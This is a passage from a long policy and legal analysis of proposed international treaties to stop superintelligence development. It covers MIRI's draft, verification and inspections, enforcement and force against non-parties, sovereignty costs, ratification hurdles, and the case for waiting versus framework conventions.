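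Some lawyers are less pessimistic about detection. The legal scholars Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain frontier AI development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

Deciding how much certainty is enough is a political question as well as a technical one. In 1963, the Soviet Union offered about three on-site inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* points out that neither figure came from a seismologist. Each government was deciding how much doubt it could accept. They failed to agree, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspections. Negotiators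 on AI could make a similar compromise by limiting only the largest training runs, which are easiest to detect. That would suit a government that mainly wanted to slow its rivals, but not one that believed a single hidden project could kill everyone.

### Inspecting a suspected site

Continuous monitoring covers only the sites that a state has declared. For other sites, the MIRI draft provides for challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to places where someone suspects a breach. The host must open the site within 24 hours after the Executive Council calls for an inspection. Until then, officials from another party may search any vehicle that leaves, which is sensible because a few lorries could carry a thousand H100s. No party has to accept more than 20 of these inspections a year.

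Scher and colleagues took this mechanism from the Chemical Weapons Convention but nearly reversed its voting rule. The convention lets an inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of the members of its Executive Council vote to stop it. The MIRI draft requires every member of its Executive Council to agree, so either the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory, where a secret project would probably be most advanced. The inspected state must also approve the inspectors, but a country without a seat on the Council could not veto the inspection itself.

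The chemical weapons rule is better as written, but it has had little effect, because no state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China to depend more on their own intelligence services. The draft requires the Coalition Technical Body to give both countries everything it learns, and it forbids parties to interfere with one another's satellites or hide things from them. If China refused an inspection, American officials would judge for themselves whether it had broken the treaty, although they might struggle to convince anyone else.

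Whistleblowers could fill some of the gap. The draft cancels any confidentiality agreement that would stop them from reporting a breach, and requires parties to offer asylum to them and their families. The IAEA's system has no explicit protection of this kind. Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programmes and interviews are likely to be effective, and a secret project to build superintelligence would need staff who accepted the risk to their own lives.

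The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), at Uppsala University in Sweden, examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties and concluded that an AI treaty would probably need a hybrid of existing inspection systems. The MIRI draft already combines permanent monitoring like the IAEA's with inspections like those for chemical weapons and satellite provisions like those in Cold War treaties. The workload could be very large. The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, whereas the MIRI draft would cover computing clusters hardly bigger than those of a well-funded university laboratory. Governments would have to move many of these clusters into shared data centres before inspectors could keep up.

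### Deciding that a state has broken the treaty

If American intelligence found an undeclared cluster in China, the United States would notify China under Article XI of the MIRI draft. China would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the explanation was unsatisfactory, the United States could go to the Executive Council, which can order extra monitoring, make a state give up its chips, call for sanctions or recommend force.

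But the consensus rule applies here too, and neither Article III nor Article XI requires an accused member to abstain. China could veto a finding that it had broken the treaty, and the United States could likewise veto a finding against itself. Better monitoring would not resolve this legal objection. The draft also sets no deadline for the Council's decision and gives no role to a court.

The IAEA's board can condemn a state over its objections because it decides by vote. In 2005 it found Iran in breach of its nuclear safeguards agreement by 22 votes to 1, with 12 abstentions. The web version of the MIRI draft is closer to this model, with a larger council and majority voting. Majority voting makes it easier to establish a breach officially, but the finding against Iran did not stop it from enriching uranium.

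The great powers have usually preferred to enforce arms control themselves. When the United States concluded that Russia was violating the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, it withdrew in 2019 rather than ask a tribunal to rule. In a treaty between rivals, the main penalty for a breach is often that the other side may leave. That penalty is poorly suited to a treaty against superintelligence, because by leaving, the injured party would restart the race it joined the treaty to prevent.

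### Making a party comply

The MIRI draft would first respond to a breach with ordinary pressure, such as trade restrictions, frozen assets and visa bans. Sanctions on AI could be unusually effective against most countries because few companies make AI chips. They would be less effective against China, which is developing its own supply chain, and hardest to use against the United States, where Nvidia is based. International sanctions helped bring Iran to a nuclear agreement in 2015, but they didn't persuade North Korea to give up its nuclear weapons.

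A state could also withdraw from the treaty. The draft requires twelve months' notice, during which the state must hand over its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment or disable them permanently. Scher and colleagues say this requirement goes beyond the withdrawal terms they could readily find in past treaties. The requirement would be difficult to enforce, since a state may withdraw only when it believes its supreme interests are in danger, and a government in that position is unlikely to destroy its most valuable computers to comply with a treaty it is leaving.

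Countries might be able to punish breaches through hardware where a court couldn't. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States and China could install switches that let either country permanently disable the other's chips. Alternatively, chips could stop working unless several countries regularly renewed their licences, or countries could keep important data centres on the territory of a third state, which could seize them. None of these penalties would need the violator's cooperation. Of such measures, the draft includes only a possible mechanism for the Executive Council to switch off chips remotely, which would again be subject to the veto. Each country would also be tempted to use its switch in an unrelated crisis, and both governments would worry about hackers.

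### States outside the treaty

Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty does not bind non-parties, and Article 35 allows them to take on an obligation only by accepting it expressly and in writing. If Brazil did not join the MIRI draft treaty, a Brazilian company could train a model of any size without breaching it.

There are two main ways to bind a state that hasn't joined a treaty. The treaty's rule can become customary law, although this usually takes years and a state that objects persistently from the start may escape it. The UN Security Council can also impose duties on every UN member. In 2004 it required all states, including those that had never joined the relevant treaties, to adopt laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other private groups.

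Under the MIRI draft, parties would first respond to outsiders by restricting exports. They would normally refuse to sell them AI chips or the equipment to make them, and would need authorisation to sell them other advanced chips, including those in many phones and cars. This is legally the easiest part of the draft's policy towards outsiders, because states are largely free to decide what they export, and trade agreements generally contain exceptions for national security. Outsiders could still rent monitored chips over the internet, though Scher and colleagues suggest that parties could stop that too.

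Taiwan needs a different arrangement. It produces most of the world's AI chips, but most governments do not recognise it as a state, so it might be unable to join a treaty. The IAEA already inspects Taiwan's nuclear facilities under an agreement with Taiwan and the United States, even though Taiwan is not a party to the NPT. Scher and colleagues suggest copying this arrangement.

### Force against an outsider

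Article XII of the MIRI draft goes much further. A party may take "Protective Actions" against any state or group, even one that has not joined the agreement, if there is credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence in breach of the agreement's limits, or is about to. These actions include cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. They must be necessary and proportionate, and parties must normally try peaceful measures first. The Executive Council reviews an attack only afterwards. In the web version, *Article XII* is nearly identical, except that the Council would also report to a conference of all the parties.

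The idea predates the draft. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* traces it to a 2023 *Time* article in which Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that countries should be willing to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Scher and colleagues argue that most agreements leave such threats unspoken, and that stating them openly strengthens deterrence and makes misuse easier to prevent.

It can also be compared with the UN Charter, which bans the threat or use of force between states in Article 2(4). In the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*, the lawyers Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen list only three exceptions: the consent of the affected state, authorisation by the Security Council, and self-defence against an actual or imminent armed attack.

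A party to the MIRI draft could be said to have consented to Article XII by ratifying it. Members of the African Union have similarly accepted the Union's right to intervene in a member state to stop genocide, war crimes or crimes against humanity, but that requires a decision by the Union's assembly, while the MIRI draft lets one state act alone. Lawyers also disagree about whether such consent is still valid if the government objects at the time of the attack. A state outside the treaty has not consented, and the parties cannot give one another a right to attack it, because Article 103 of the UN Charter overrides conflicting treaties. Parties to the draft would promise not to treat a Protective Action as aggression, but a non-party would not be bound by that promise and could lawfully fight back if the attack was illegal.

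The Security Council could make an attack on a country outside the treaty lawful. That would take nine of its fifteen votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France, so agreement between Washington and Beijing would not be enough. This might work against an isolated country. All five permanent members supported sanctions on North Korea in 2006, after it had left the NPT. It would not work against Russia, and probably not against a close ally of any permanent member. The MIRI draft lists an appeal to the Security Council among the steps that should normally come before force, but it doesn't require the appeal to succeed. A party that lost the vote could therefore comply with the draft and still breach the UN Charter by bombing a data centre.

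Scher and colleagues rely mainly on self-defence. Article XII of their draft cites Article 51 of the UN Charter and states that self-defence "may require pre-emptive actions", because superintelligence would be so dangerous and develop so quickly. Article 51 refers to cases where "an armed attack occurs". Many governments also accept a right to respond to an imminent attack, but Corn and Jensen conclude that China's AI development is extremely unlikely to qualify as one. Their analysis, however, concerns ordinary competition between states, not a machine that might kill everyone. That greater danger strengthens the moral case for acting, but the legal problem remains that a company that loses control of its own AI isn't attacking anybody.

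The best argument for the draft is that waiting for an attack would be pointless if nobody could survive it. Some lawyers ask whether a state has reached its last chance to defend itself, rather than how many days remain, but even they require an attack to be on its way. States can also plead necessity when they break a rule to avoid a grave and imminent danger. This plea sounds closer to the case of a runaway AI, but it can't excuse a breach of the most fundamental rules of international law, which most lawyers say include the ban on aggression.

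Scher and colleagues cite as precedents the bombing of Iraq in 1998, the American and Israeli strikes on Iran in June 2025, and the Stuxnet computer worm, which damaged Iranian centrifuges. These show that states sometimes attack weapons programmes, but not that international law permits it. When Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981 and called it self-defence, the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack.

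Cyber sabotage has a better chance of being legal. Corn and Jensen think that most operations to corrupt another country's training data would fall below the threshold of force, although they could still break the rule against coercive intervention in a state's internal affairs. Whether they do depends largely on whether the saboteur is trying to dictate the other state's choices. The MIRI draft would make this intent easy to prove, because it requires the attacker to publish its purpose and its conditions for stopping. The law is unsettled for operations that cause more serious harm. Hines's *Reinterpreting the Legality of Forcible Self-Defence in Response to Non-Kinetic Cyber Attacks* finds no consensus on how Articles 2(4) and 51 apply to cyber attacks, especially those without physical effects.

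If the developer were a private group, an attacking state might argue that the host government was "unwilling or unable" to stop it. Some states use this doctrine to justify strikes on terrorists abroad, and others reject it. Terranova (2023) examines the doctrine in relation to AI and discusses removing the "unable" part. A poor country would then not become a lawful target merely because it lacked the means to control a company on its territory.

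An attacker would also have to obey the laws of war, even if its reasons for attacking were lawful. An analysis of Iran's strikes on data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, published in the law journal Just Security, found that the bombardment "undeniably initiated" an international armed conflict. A single strike on a data centre would probably have the same result, however narrow its aim. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) explains that an attacker must treat a data centre as civilian unless it contributes effectively to military action or its owners intend it to. Even then, the attacker must weigh the harm to civilians who depend on it. A data centre where a company was training a superintelligence to cure diseases might well count as civilian. Under the MIRI draft, parties should minimise harm to civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements", which is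 a weaker standard than existing law.

### The defensive coalition

MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) defends the arrangement by comparing it to wartime alliances between rivals who faced a common threat, such as the Western Allies and the Soviet Union in the Second World War, or China's Nationalists and Communists against Japan. MIRI argues that deterrence would fail because some powerful people believe superintelligence would make them rich and dominant, so the coalition would have to make it impossible for them to build it. MIRI adds that the United States spent more than 40% of its GDP on the war at its peak, and expects a halt to AI to cost far less.

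The comparison explains well why the United States and China might cooperate despite their rivalry, but it is a much weaker defence of Article XII, because the Allies were fighting countries that had already attacked. MIRI acknowledges that critics could reasonably object that the threat from superintelligence isn't clear, external or possible to defeat, and replies that it will become clearer. Wartime alliances also tend to be quarrelsome and short, whereas a halt to AI might have to last for decades. Chinese Nationalists and Communists, for example, fought each other in 1941 while Japan still occupied much of the country.

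MIRI's other answer is that force would rarely be necessary. Aaron Scher argues in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that a nuclear weapon gives its owner an advantage, but a superintelligence that nobody can control would kill its owner too. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise argue in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* that leaders who understood this would have little reason to cheat, because "They don't want to die either." This is persuasive about leaders who share MIRI's view of the danger, but those who don't are the most likely to need deterring. A country could also benefit from cheating long before building a superintelligence, since a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP would break the treaty and could still be useful to an army.

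### AI agents that obey treaties

*Treaty-Following AI* proposes AI agents that would refuse to breach a chosen treaty, which would move part of the enforcement into the AI systems themselves. Such an agent would refuse an official's order to start a forbidden training run or break into another country's power grid. No court or foreign inspector would have to intervene at that moment, and a state could make a promise that would be awkward to break. The article mainly aims to constrain agents that governments use and leaves private companies' agents for later work.

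The article lists three obstacles that agreements on AI would face without such agents: intrusive monitoring, loopholes, and the risk that leading countries fail to keep promises to share the benefits of AI. An agent that followed a treaty's purpose as well as its wording could at least reduce the loophole problem.

The proposal also faces legal hurdles. Agents would have to interpret treaties correctly, either under the Vienna Convention or under special rules with a body to settle disputes. States would also need to agree on who is responsible when an agent misinterprets a treaty. The article rejects making AI systems legal persons and instead favours treating an agent's actions as those of the state that deployed it. A government could not escape blame by saying that its software had misread the treaty.

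The technical problems are harder. *Treaty-Following AI* argues that improvements in AI's legal reasoning make the idea increasingly feasible, but acknowledges that constraints remain. Scher and Thiergart thought a similar proposal was probably feasible for the AI systems of 2024 after a few years of work. For much more capable systems, they expected it to be perhaps as difficult as AI alignment, or making AI do what people intend. If engineers could reliably solve alignment, MIRI's main reason for a ban would largely disappear. Other states would also need to check that a government was using only treaty-following agents. A cheating state could keep an ordinary model on a few hidden chips, and inspectors and spies would again have to find those chips.

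## What states would give up

The clauses that make an AI treaty easier to enforce are mostly the ones governments would find hardest to accept. Critics usually describe this as a loss of sovereignty, meaning a state's authority over its own affairs. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, argues that an agreement should preserve sovereignty where it can, because a state that has given up too much is more likely to break the agreement. But the term covers at least four kinds of loss, which would affect different countries.

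### Industry, lead, secrets and authority

A government would lose some control over its own companies and scientists. Under the MIRI draft, the Executive Council could cap the number of AI chips made each year, and a factory that inspectors couldn't monitor would have to stop making them. Parties could not fund, teach or publish banned research. Data centres could stay in private hands, although owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a shared site and use them remotely. The compute cap treaty has fewer such rules, but Miotti and Wasil also propose that governments build and test a way to halt AI development quickly in an emergency. These clauses would restrict the United States and China most, followed by Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, which respectively make chips, memory and chipmaking machines. They would have little effect on a country without an AI developer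 or a chip factory.

The cap on training threatens any state that expects to stay ahead in AI. In 2026 that was the United States, whose models were about seven months ahead of China's by the estimate that Finke uses. The MIRI draft would also make it harder for China to catch up in chips. It restricts research into better AI chips and better ways of making them, and it requires the whole Executive Council to consent to any transfer of chip-making equipment. The United States could therefore veto the sale of a Dutch lithography machine to a Chinese factory for as long as the treaty lasted.

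Inspection clauses would expose developers' secrets. The Coalition Technical Body can see a developer's code and data before a mid-sized training run and ask for copies of the model during and after it. Scher and colleagues offer some protection by barring inspectors from taking data away and by allowing military or intelligence sites more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors. But if the French company Mistral wanted to train such a model, the American and Chinese governments would learn about its methods through that body, and France would have no matching right to learn about theirs. The web version, MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, would suit France better because the treaty's agency does not share information about a declared run unless it finds a violation.

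Finally, states would hand authority to an international body. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, an amendment binds only the states that accept it, unless the treaty provides otherwise, as the MIRI draft does. Under that draft, an amendment takes effect once the Executive Council agrees. Other parties can suggest changes, but the Council may ignore them. A country that disliked an amendment could withdraw, but it would have to surrender its large chip clusters. The United States and China would lose little authority, since each has a veto. The loss would fall mainly on countries that have their own AI industries but no seat on the Council, such as France, Japan and South Korea. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would transfer less authority, because it leaves enforcement to national governments.

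### The case for keeping the American lead

McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, argue that the United States should refuse to pay any of these costs. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, published their essay on 29 January 2025. McBride lectures on AI, government and policy at the Oxford Internet Institute, and Thierer works on technology policy at the R Street Institute, a think tank. Neither writes as an international lawyer. They discuss AI treaties in general and name none of the five proposals, and the MIRI draft did not yet exist. Their argument runs as follows:

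1. The United States leads the world in AI, and its national security depends partly on that lead.
2. China is trying to erode the lead, and many other governments want a say over a technology they don't build.
3. Advocates of treaties exaggerate the dangers. Recent research suggests that AI is unlikely to create new chemical, biological or nuclear threats.
4. Countries can't agree on what "safe" or "aligned" AI means, and a global accord could restrict speech that the US Constitution protects.
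5. Nobody could check compliance without deep access to models, data and code, which competitors would refuse.
6. Authoritarian states would stay out or cheat. China declined to sign even a non-binding blueprint on military AI. Binding limits would therefore slow the United States while its rivals caught up or overtook it.

McBride and Thierer conclude that American officials should keep talking to other governments about AI safety but accept no binding constraints.

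The United States still leads China in AI, but by only seven months. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher objects that racing ahead of China leaves only a couple of months to solve every safety problem.

Their confident dismissal of the dangers has held up poorly. In May 2025, Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Nobody had shown that the model could do so, but the precaution suggests that Anthropic took the risk seriously.

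McBride and Thierer also expected the Paris AI summit of February 2025 to start moving towards binding requirements. It produced a non-binding statement, which China signed and the United States did not. China gave up very little by signing, so this is weak evidence that it would keep a treaty. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites better evidence for the essay's view of China. Alibaba's chief executive announced a roadmap towards superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, used that announcement to argue that a moratorium by the United States alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

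Some of the essay's objections don't apply to the drafts. The MIRI draft and the compute cap treaty mainly limit the number of calculations in a training run, so states don't need to agree on what values a chatbot should have. McBride and Thierer also contrast AI with nuclear weapons, which need scarce components that inspectors can track, but advanced AI chips are scarce and trackable too. Their objection about access is stronger, since the MIRI draft requires the code and data that they expect companies to withhold.

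The essay's conclusion depends on only the United States keeping its promise. Scher and colleagues agree that an American pause alone would be nearly useless, and think it might gain six months before a Chinese company caught up. Their draft would bind China as well. The two sides disagree about whether anyone could hold China to the limits, and whether winning the race would be a victory. *The Global Risk in Trump's AI Action Plan* (2025), published on the international law blog Opinio Juris, argues that the American plan to export AI technology to allies and deny it to China contributes to an arms race. If so, trying to keep the lead makes the rivalry that McBride and Thierer fear more likely.

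### The costs MIRI accepts

Scher and colleagues acknowledge several of the same drawbacks. They write that their agreement would mean giving up the American lead in AI and some of the technology's benefits. It would also create openings for authoritarian abuse, and verification could leak sensitive information. They also expect industry and financial markets to suffer losses.

The United States may give up less of its lead over China than the draft's supporters concede. The draft lets companies keep running models they trained before it took effect, even those far above the new ceiling, but bars everyone from training more of that size. A Chinese company that was seven months behind could not lawfully catch up by training a larger model. The United States would lose the chance to extend its lead but could keep much of it. China would probably notice this and ask for something in return.

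The lost benefits are harder to estimate. Existing models would stay in use, and specialised research in fields such as drug discovery and robotics would stay legal. States would give up more capable general-purpose models. Finke assumes governments would expect such models to raise economic growth substantially for years. The loss would grow with the length of the halt, and Scher and colleagues want an agreement that could last for decades, though they acknowledge that even a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially.

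The authoritarian risk arises because a government enforcing the rules at home would need to track researchers, monitor data centres and punish people for banned work. In a post on countries outside the agreement, MIRI adds that researchers who moved abroad to continue such work should know they risk arrest. Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative is worse, because a private company that built a controllable superintelligence might leave perhaps one to ten people in charge of the most powerful technology in history. They suggest limiting the new powers through narrow legal authority, multilateral control and transparency. Few of those limits are in the draft. Neither Article VIII nor Article IX gives a researcher a right of appeal, and the home state may sit in on interviews with foreign inspectors even if the scientist being interviewed is afraid of that state.

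Scher and colleagues accept all these sacrifices because they believe racing towards superintelligence is more dangerous. They write that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10%, and that governments strictly regulate nuclear power and other industries for risks hundreds of times less likely.

A 10% risk would justify very large sacrifices, but only if the treaty removed most of it and no less demanding policy could. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) makes a related point, criticizing the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for arguing much more fully that superintelligence is dangerous than that a treaty is the best remedy or that states need one now. Scher and colleagues address part of this criticism by answering objections about shorter pauses, automated safety research and defensive technology.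 Still, if the agreement collapsed after ten years, its members would have made those sacrifices and might face the same danger with less trust between them.

### Approval at home

An American president who accepted these concessions would still need two-thirds of the Senate to approve the treaty, so 34 of the 100 senators could block it. In 1999 the Senate voted 51 to 48 against a treaty banning all nuclear tests, which the United States has not ratified since. In 2010 it approved New START, a fairly modest limit on nuclear weapons, with only six votes to spare.

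Senators can also attach conditions. When they approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, they forbade inspectors from sending samples taken in the United States to foreign laboratories. The law Congress passed the next year to carry out the convention lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. Scher and colleagues cite this law as a precedent for making American companies obey a treaty, but it is equally a precedent for Congress weakening the inspections their draft depends on.

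A president could avoid the two-thirds rule by asking both houses to approve the agreement as an ordinary law, as Richard Nixon did in 1972 for limits on missile launchers. Either way, Congress would have to create penalties for banned research, and those penalties might violate the First Amendment's protection of speech. Scher says in his talk that the courts have never settled the question. A 1946 law makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment someone thinks of it, but the main case that tested it ended without a binding ruling. Ratifying a treaty would not solve this, because the Supreme Court held in 1957 that treaties cannot override constitutional rights. The Fifth Amendment would also require the government to compensate owners if it seized their chips.

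AI companies would have plenty of money to fight such laws. Scher compares Nvidia's stock market value, $4 trillion in August 2025, with the roughly $10 billion market for the ozone-depleting chemicals that governments banned in the 1980s. A company's value isn't directly comparable to a market's size, but the gap is still enormous.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reports that members of both houses of Congress have asked for concrete proposals, and suggests that ratification may become easier as people learn about the danger. Roussel and colleagues cite polling in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. This polling is encouraging for MIRI, but it is much easier to support that principle than to support allowing Chinese inspectors into Texas.

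China would face different hurdles. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress ratifies major treaties and is unlikely to defy the party leadership. Persuading the leadership is harder. *Local detours on a narrow path*, a post on an online forum, complains that people who design AI treaties rarely ask how their ideas would be received in China. Beijing might then struggle to make provincial governments shut down data centres they had paid for.

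### Duties without a vote

Other countries have a simpler objection because they would take on nearly all the duties of the United States and China with almost none of the power. In its summary of the November text, MIRI describes the Executive Council as "initially and perhaps ultimately" those two countries. American and Chinese officials could, for example, interview a Japanese scientist or place auditors in a Japanese laboratory, but Japan could attend the Council's discussions only if invited and could not vote. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to countries that stayed out.

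Scher and colleagues answer that the Council can grow, and that states should negotiate its membership. They kept it small so it could change the rules quickly. They also have its members pay the regular budget, whereas under the web version every party pays. MIRI acknowledges that the other costs of joining would burden small economies most, and proposes that richer members share those costs and give poorer ones access to their computing clusters.

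These answers will satisfy some countries more than others. The Netherlands could demand a seat because the world needs its lithography machines, but Kenya has no such leverage. The web version does more for Kenya because it gives every party a vote.

The NPT shows that states will sometimes accept an unequal bargain. It lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to everyone else, yet 191 states have joined. Many of them resent how slowly the five have disarmed, and 122 states voted in 2017 to adopt a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons. The MIRI draft is fairer than the NPT in one important respect, because its ceiling on training also applies to the United States and China. Without a treaty, Kenya would have no say over American and Chinese AI.

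### What states would get in return

Every treaty limits what a state may do. In 1921 Germany refused to let a British steamship, the *Wimbledon*, carry munitions through the Kiel Canal, although it had promised free passage in the Treaty of Versailles. Germany lost the resulting case in 1923 at the Permanent Court of International Justice, which held that the right to make such promises is part of sovereignty. A state gives up some freedom because it wants other states to do the same. Miotti (2026) argues in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. If governments agreed with him, they would give up very little by banning it.

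Roussel and colleagues use game theory to study when this exchange would serve both sides. In their model, two states each choose to race or pause, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. A simplified version shows why beliefs about the danger matter so much. Suppose the two are evenly matched, a safe victory is worth 1, defeat is worth 0 and catastrophe is worth −C. If both pause, each has an even chance of eventually winning safely, which is worth 0.5. If one cheats and is certain to win the race, with a probability p of catastrophe, cheating is worth:

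(1 − p) − p × C

At a 15% risk, a government gains by cheating unless it considers catastrophe more than 2.3 times as bad as victory is good. At a 1% risk, that threshold rises to 49 times. Above 50%, a government never gains by cheating. MIRI expects catastrophe to be the most likely outcome, so it considers the exchange obviously worthwhile, whereas McBride and Thierer think a government would needlessly give up the benefits of victory.

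Even if both states fear catastrophe, they may not agree to pause. In the full model, both may prefer a mutual pause but race because neither trusts the other to stop. Inspections would help most in this case. The leading state may also want to pause while the one behind sees a chance to overtake it, as McBride and Thierer predict. Roussel and colleagues think the scope for a moratorium is limited but growing. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban.

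Finke draws a similar lesson from nuclear weapons. States let IAEA inspectors into their nuclear sites, an unprecedented intrusion, because they were afraid of nuclear war. John F. Kennedy reportedly thought the Cuban Missile Crisis had at least a one in three chance of leading to nuclear war. A government that thought AI was about as dangerous as a new kind of aircraft would have no reason to accept similarly intrusive inspections.

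The exchange can also fail years after states have agreed to it. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a precedent for limits set below what states already have. Under that treaty, Japan accepted three-fifths of the battleship tonnage allowed to Britain or the United States. Many Japanese naval officers came to see the ratio as a humiliation, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it was leaving. A Chinese government could come to see a freeze on chip research the same way if it kept China permanently behind.

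## Whether binding rules come too early, and what lawyers propose instead

A government that joins an AI treaty gives something up now to avoid a danger that nobody can yet measure. Some critics would therefore wait for better evidence before making binding rules. Lawyers who think waiting is too risky have mostly proposed treaties that settle less at the start than the MIRI draft, or that deal with a different part of the problem.

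### The case for waiting

International lawyers have sometimes written rules for technologies that never arrived, with little result but no great harm. Maas (2024), in *Crafting International Institutions for Advanced AI*, recalls that they debated a treaty on the centre of the Earth in the 1950s and a worldwide regime for controlling the weather in the 1960s and 1970s.

Rules for mining the deep seabed caused more trouble. Many of the diplomats who worked on the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea between 1968 and 1982 expected companies to start mining the ocean floor for valuable metals soon. They agreed to limit production and to require companies to share their technology with developing countries. The United States refused to sign, and most other industrial countries stayed out until states rewrote the mining rules in 1994. Forty years after the talks ended, no company had started commercial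 mining on the international seabed.

Early rules can also regulate the wrong thing. The first AI treaty drafts, in 2023, capped the compute used in training, which was then the main source of new capability. That cap does not cover the capability gains that later came from inference. If states had ratified such a treaty in 2023, they would already need to renegotiate it.

States also hesitate to bind themselves while the facts are uncertain. In March 1985 they adopted a convention to protect the ozone layer that called for research and cooperation but didn't require cuts in harmful chemicals. Finke explains that they weren't sure enough to commit to specific measures. Two months later British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and in September 1987 states agreed on binding cuts in the Montreal Protocol. Anyone who wants to delay binding rules on AI can cite this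 as a case where states learned more first and then acted well. But ozone loss was slow and fairly steady, as Finke points out, whereas AI is improving exponentially.

### The case against waiting

Around 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described a problem that lawyers now call the Collingridge dilemma. When a technology is new, governments can control it fairly easily, but they don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, it is much harder to control. Maas says this is because people have come to rely on the technology, companies have a stake in keeping it as it is, and regulators have settled into one way of seeing the problem. A cap on AI training would have inconvenienced a few research groups in 2015, but by 2025 it would have threatened Nvidia and the companies filling data centres with its chips.

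Scher and colleagues add some reasons against delay that are specific to AI. The longer governments wait, the more likely it is that AI systems will speed up their own development, that chips will spread to more owners, and that more companies will learn to make chips. Any of these would make a treaty harder to verify.

Maas also warns that governments can miss their best chance. In the Baruch Plan of 1946, the United States proposed an international authority to control dangerous nuclear work everywhere. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to give up their bombs first, the talks failed, and the Soviets tested their own bomb in 1949. States didn't conclude the NPT until 1968. The two governments trusted each other so little that a better plan might have failed too, but the delay left negotiators with a much harder problem.

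Acting early doesn't guarantee that a rule will last, though. In 1899 a peace conference at The Hague banned dropping explosives from balloons for five years. Germany, France and Russia accepted the ban only while it restricted them very little, and they would not sign when delegates renewed it in 1907, after the invention of the aeroplane.

The treaties on the Earth's core and the weather are weak evidence about AI, because frontier models already exist and people use them every day. The risk of regulating the wrong thing is a much more serious concern, but it is a good reason to write rules that states can revise or end, not to go without rules.

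### Whether the text has to come first

David Manheim, a policy researcher who closely followed the pandemic treaty negotiations, argues that demanding exact treaty text before talks begin is a mistake. Countries that share a clear goal can work out the rules as they bargain. Until they bargain, nobody knows what the United States or China would refuse, so it is too early to say that either would never agree.

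Manheim uses the pandemic treaty as an example of what happens without a shared goal. In 2021 governments agreed that they needed a binding treaty but disagreed about what it should do. Some wanted fairer access to vaccines, and others wanted stronger supply chains or more attention to animal health. The agreement they adopted in 2025 does a little toward each of these aims and leaves each country in control of its own health policy.

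Manheim contrasts this with nuclear arms control. Governments wanted to avoid a nuclear war but disagreed about how, so they dealt with one part of the problem at a time: weapons tests in 1963, the spread of weapons in 1968, American and Soviet missiles in 1972, and later the protection of nuclear material. Maas sees the Baruch Plan as a lost opportunity, while Manheim thinks it shows that a complete solution rarely succeeds when one side writes it before negotiations start.

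Nuclear history supports Manheim on the order of events, but it also shows that treaties can take a long time. The first treaty limiting tests came 18 years after the bombing of Hiroshima, and Manheim concedes that the world was lucky that countries built nuclear weapons slowly in those decades. Even countries that share a goal have failed to agree on some fairly obvious rules. Every nuclear power wants to avoid a nuclear war, yet only China and India have promised not to use nuclear weapons first. With AI, people still disagree about the goal itself. McBride and Thierer, for example, want the United States to protect its lead.

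If Manheim is right, critics can't dismiss an AI treaty because the drafts have gaps. But Manheim doesn't expect drafts such as MIRI's to determine what a real treaty contains, and MIRI itself expects that states would probably deal with the parts of its web version separately. A detailed draft is still useful because it exposes problems before talks begin. For example, it is easy to overlook who could veto an inspection until someone writes down the voting rule.

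### A framework convention with protocols

*Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, a chapter by Villalobos and Maas of the Institute for Law & AI, contains the closest legal analysis of the idea of a framework convention on AI. They wrote it partly to complement the CIGI proposal of 2024.

A framework convention gives its parties broad duties, such as taking "measures" or adopting policies to meet its goals. These duties bind states as soon as the convention is in force, before there are any protocols and before anyone has spelled out what the duties require.

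Villalobos and Maas fear that, without a framework convention, states might end up with two rival treaties. The United States and its allies could agree on model safety rules light enough to protect their lead. China could bring together developing countries that felt excluded, in a treaty with strict rules on risk and strong duties to share the benefits of AI. A framework convention might draw both groups into one system, because each could accept general wording on safety and sharing and leave the details for later. Each would also know it had a right to take part in the later talks.

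This design answers well the objection that binding rules come too early. States don't have to choose a compute threshold before they know what it should be, or commit to a detailed treaty that might be hard to amend for decades. They also give up less authority at the start, since they can refuse a protocol they dislike.

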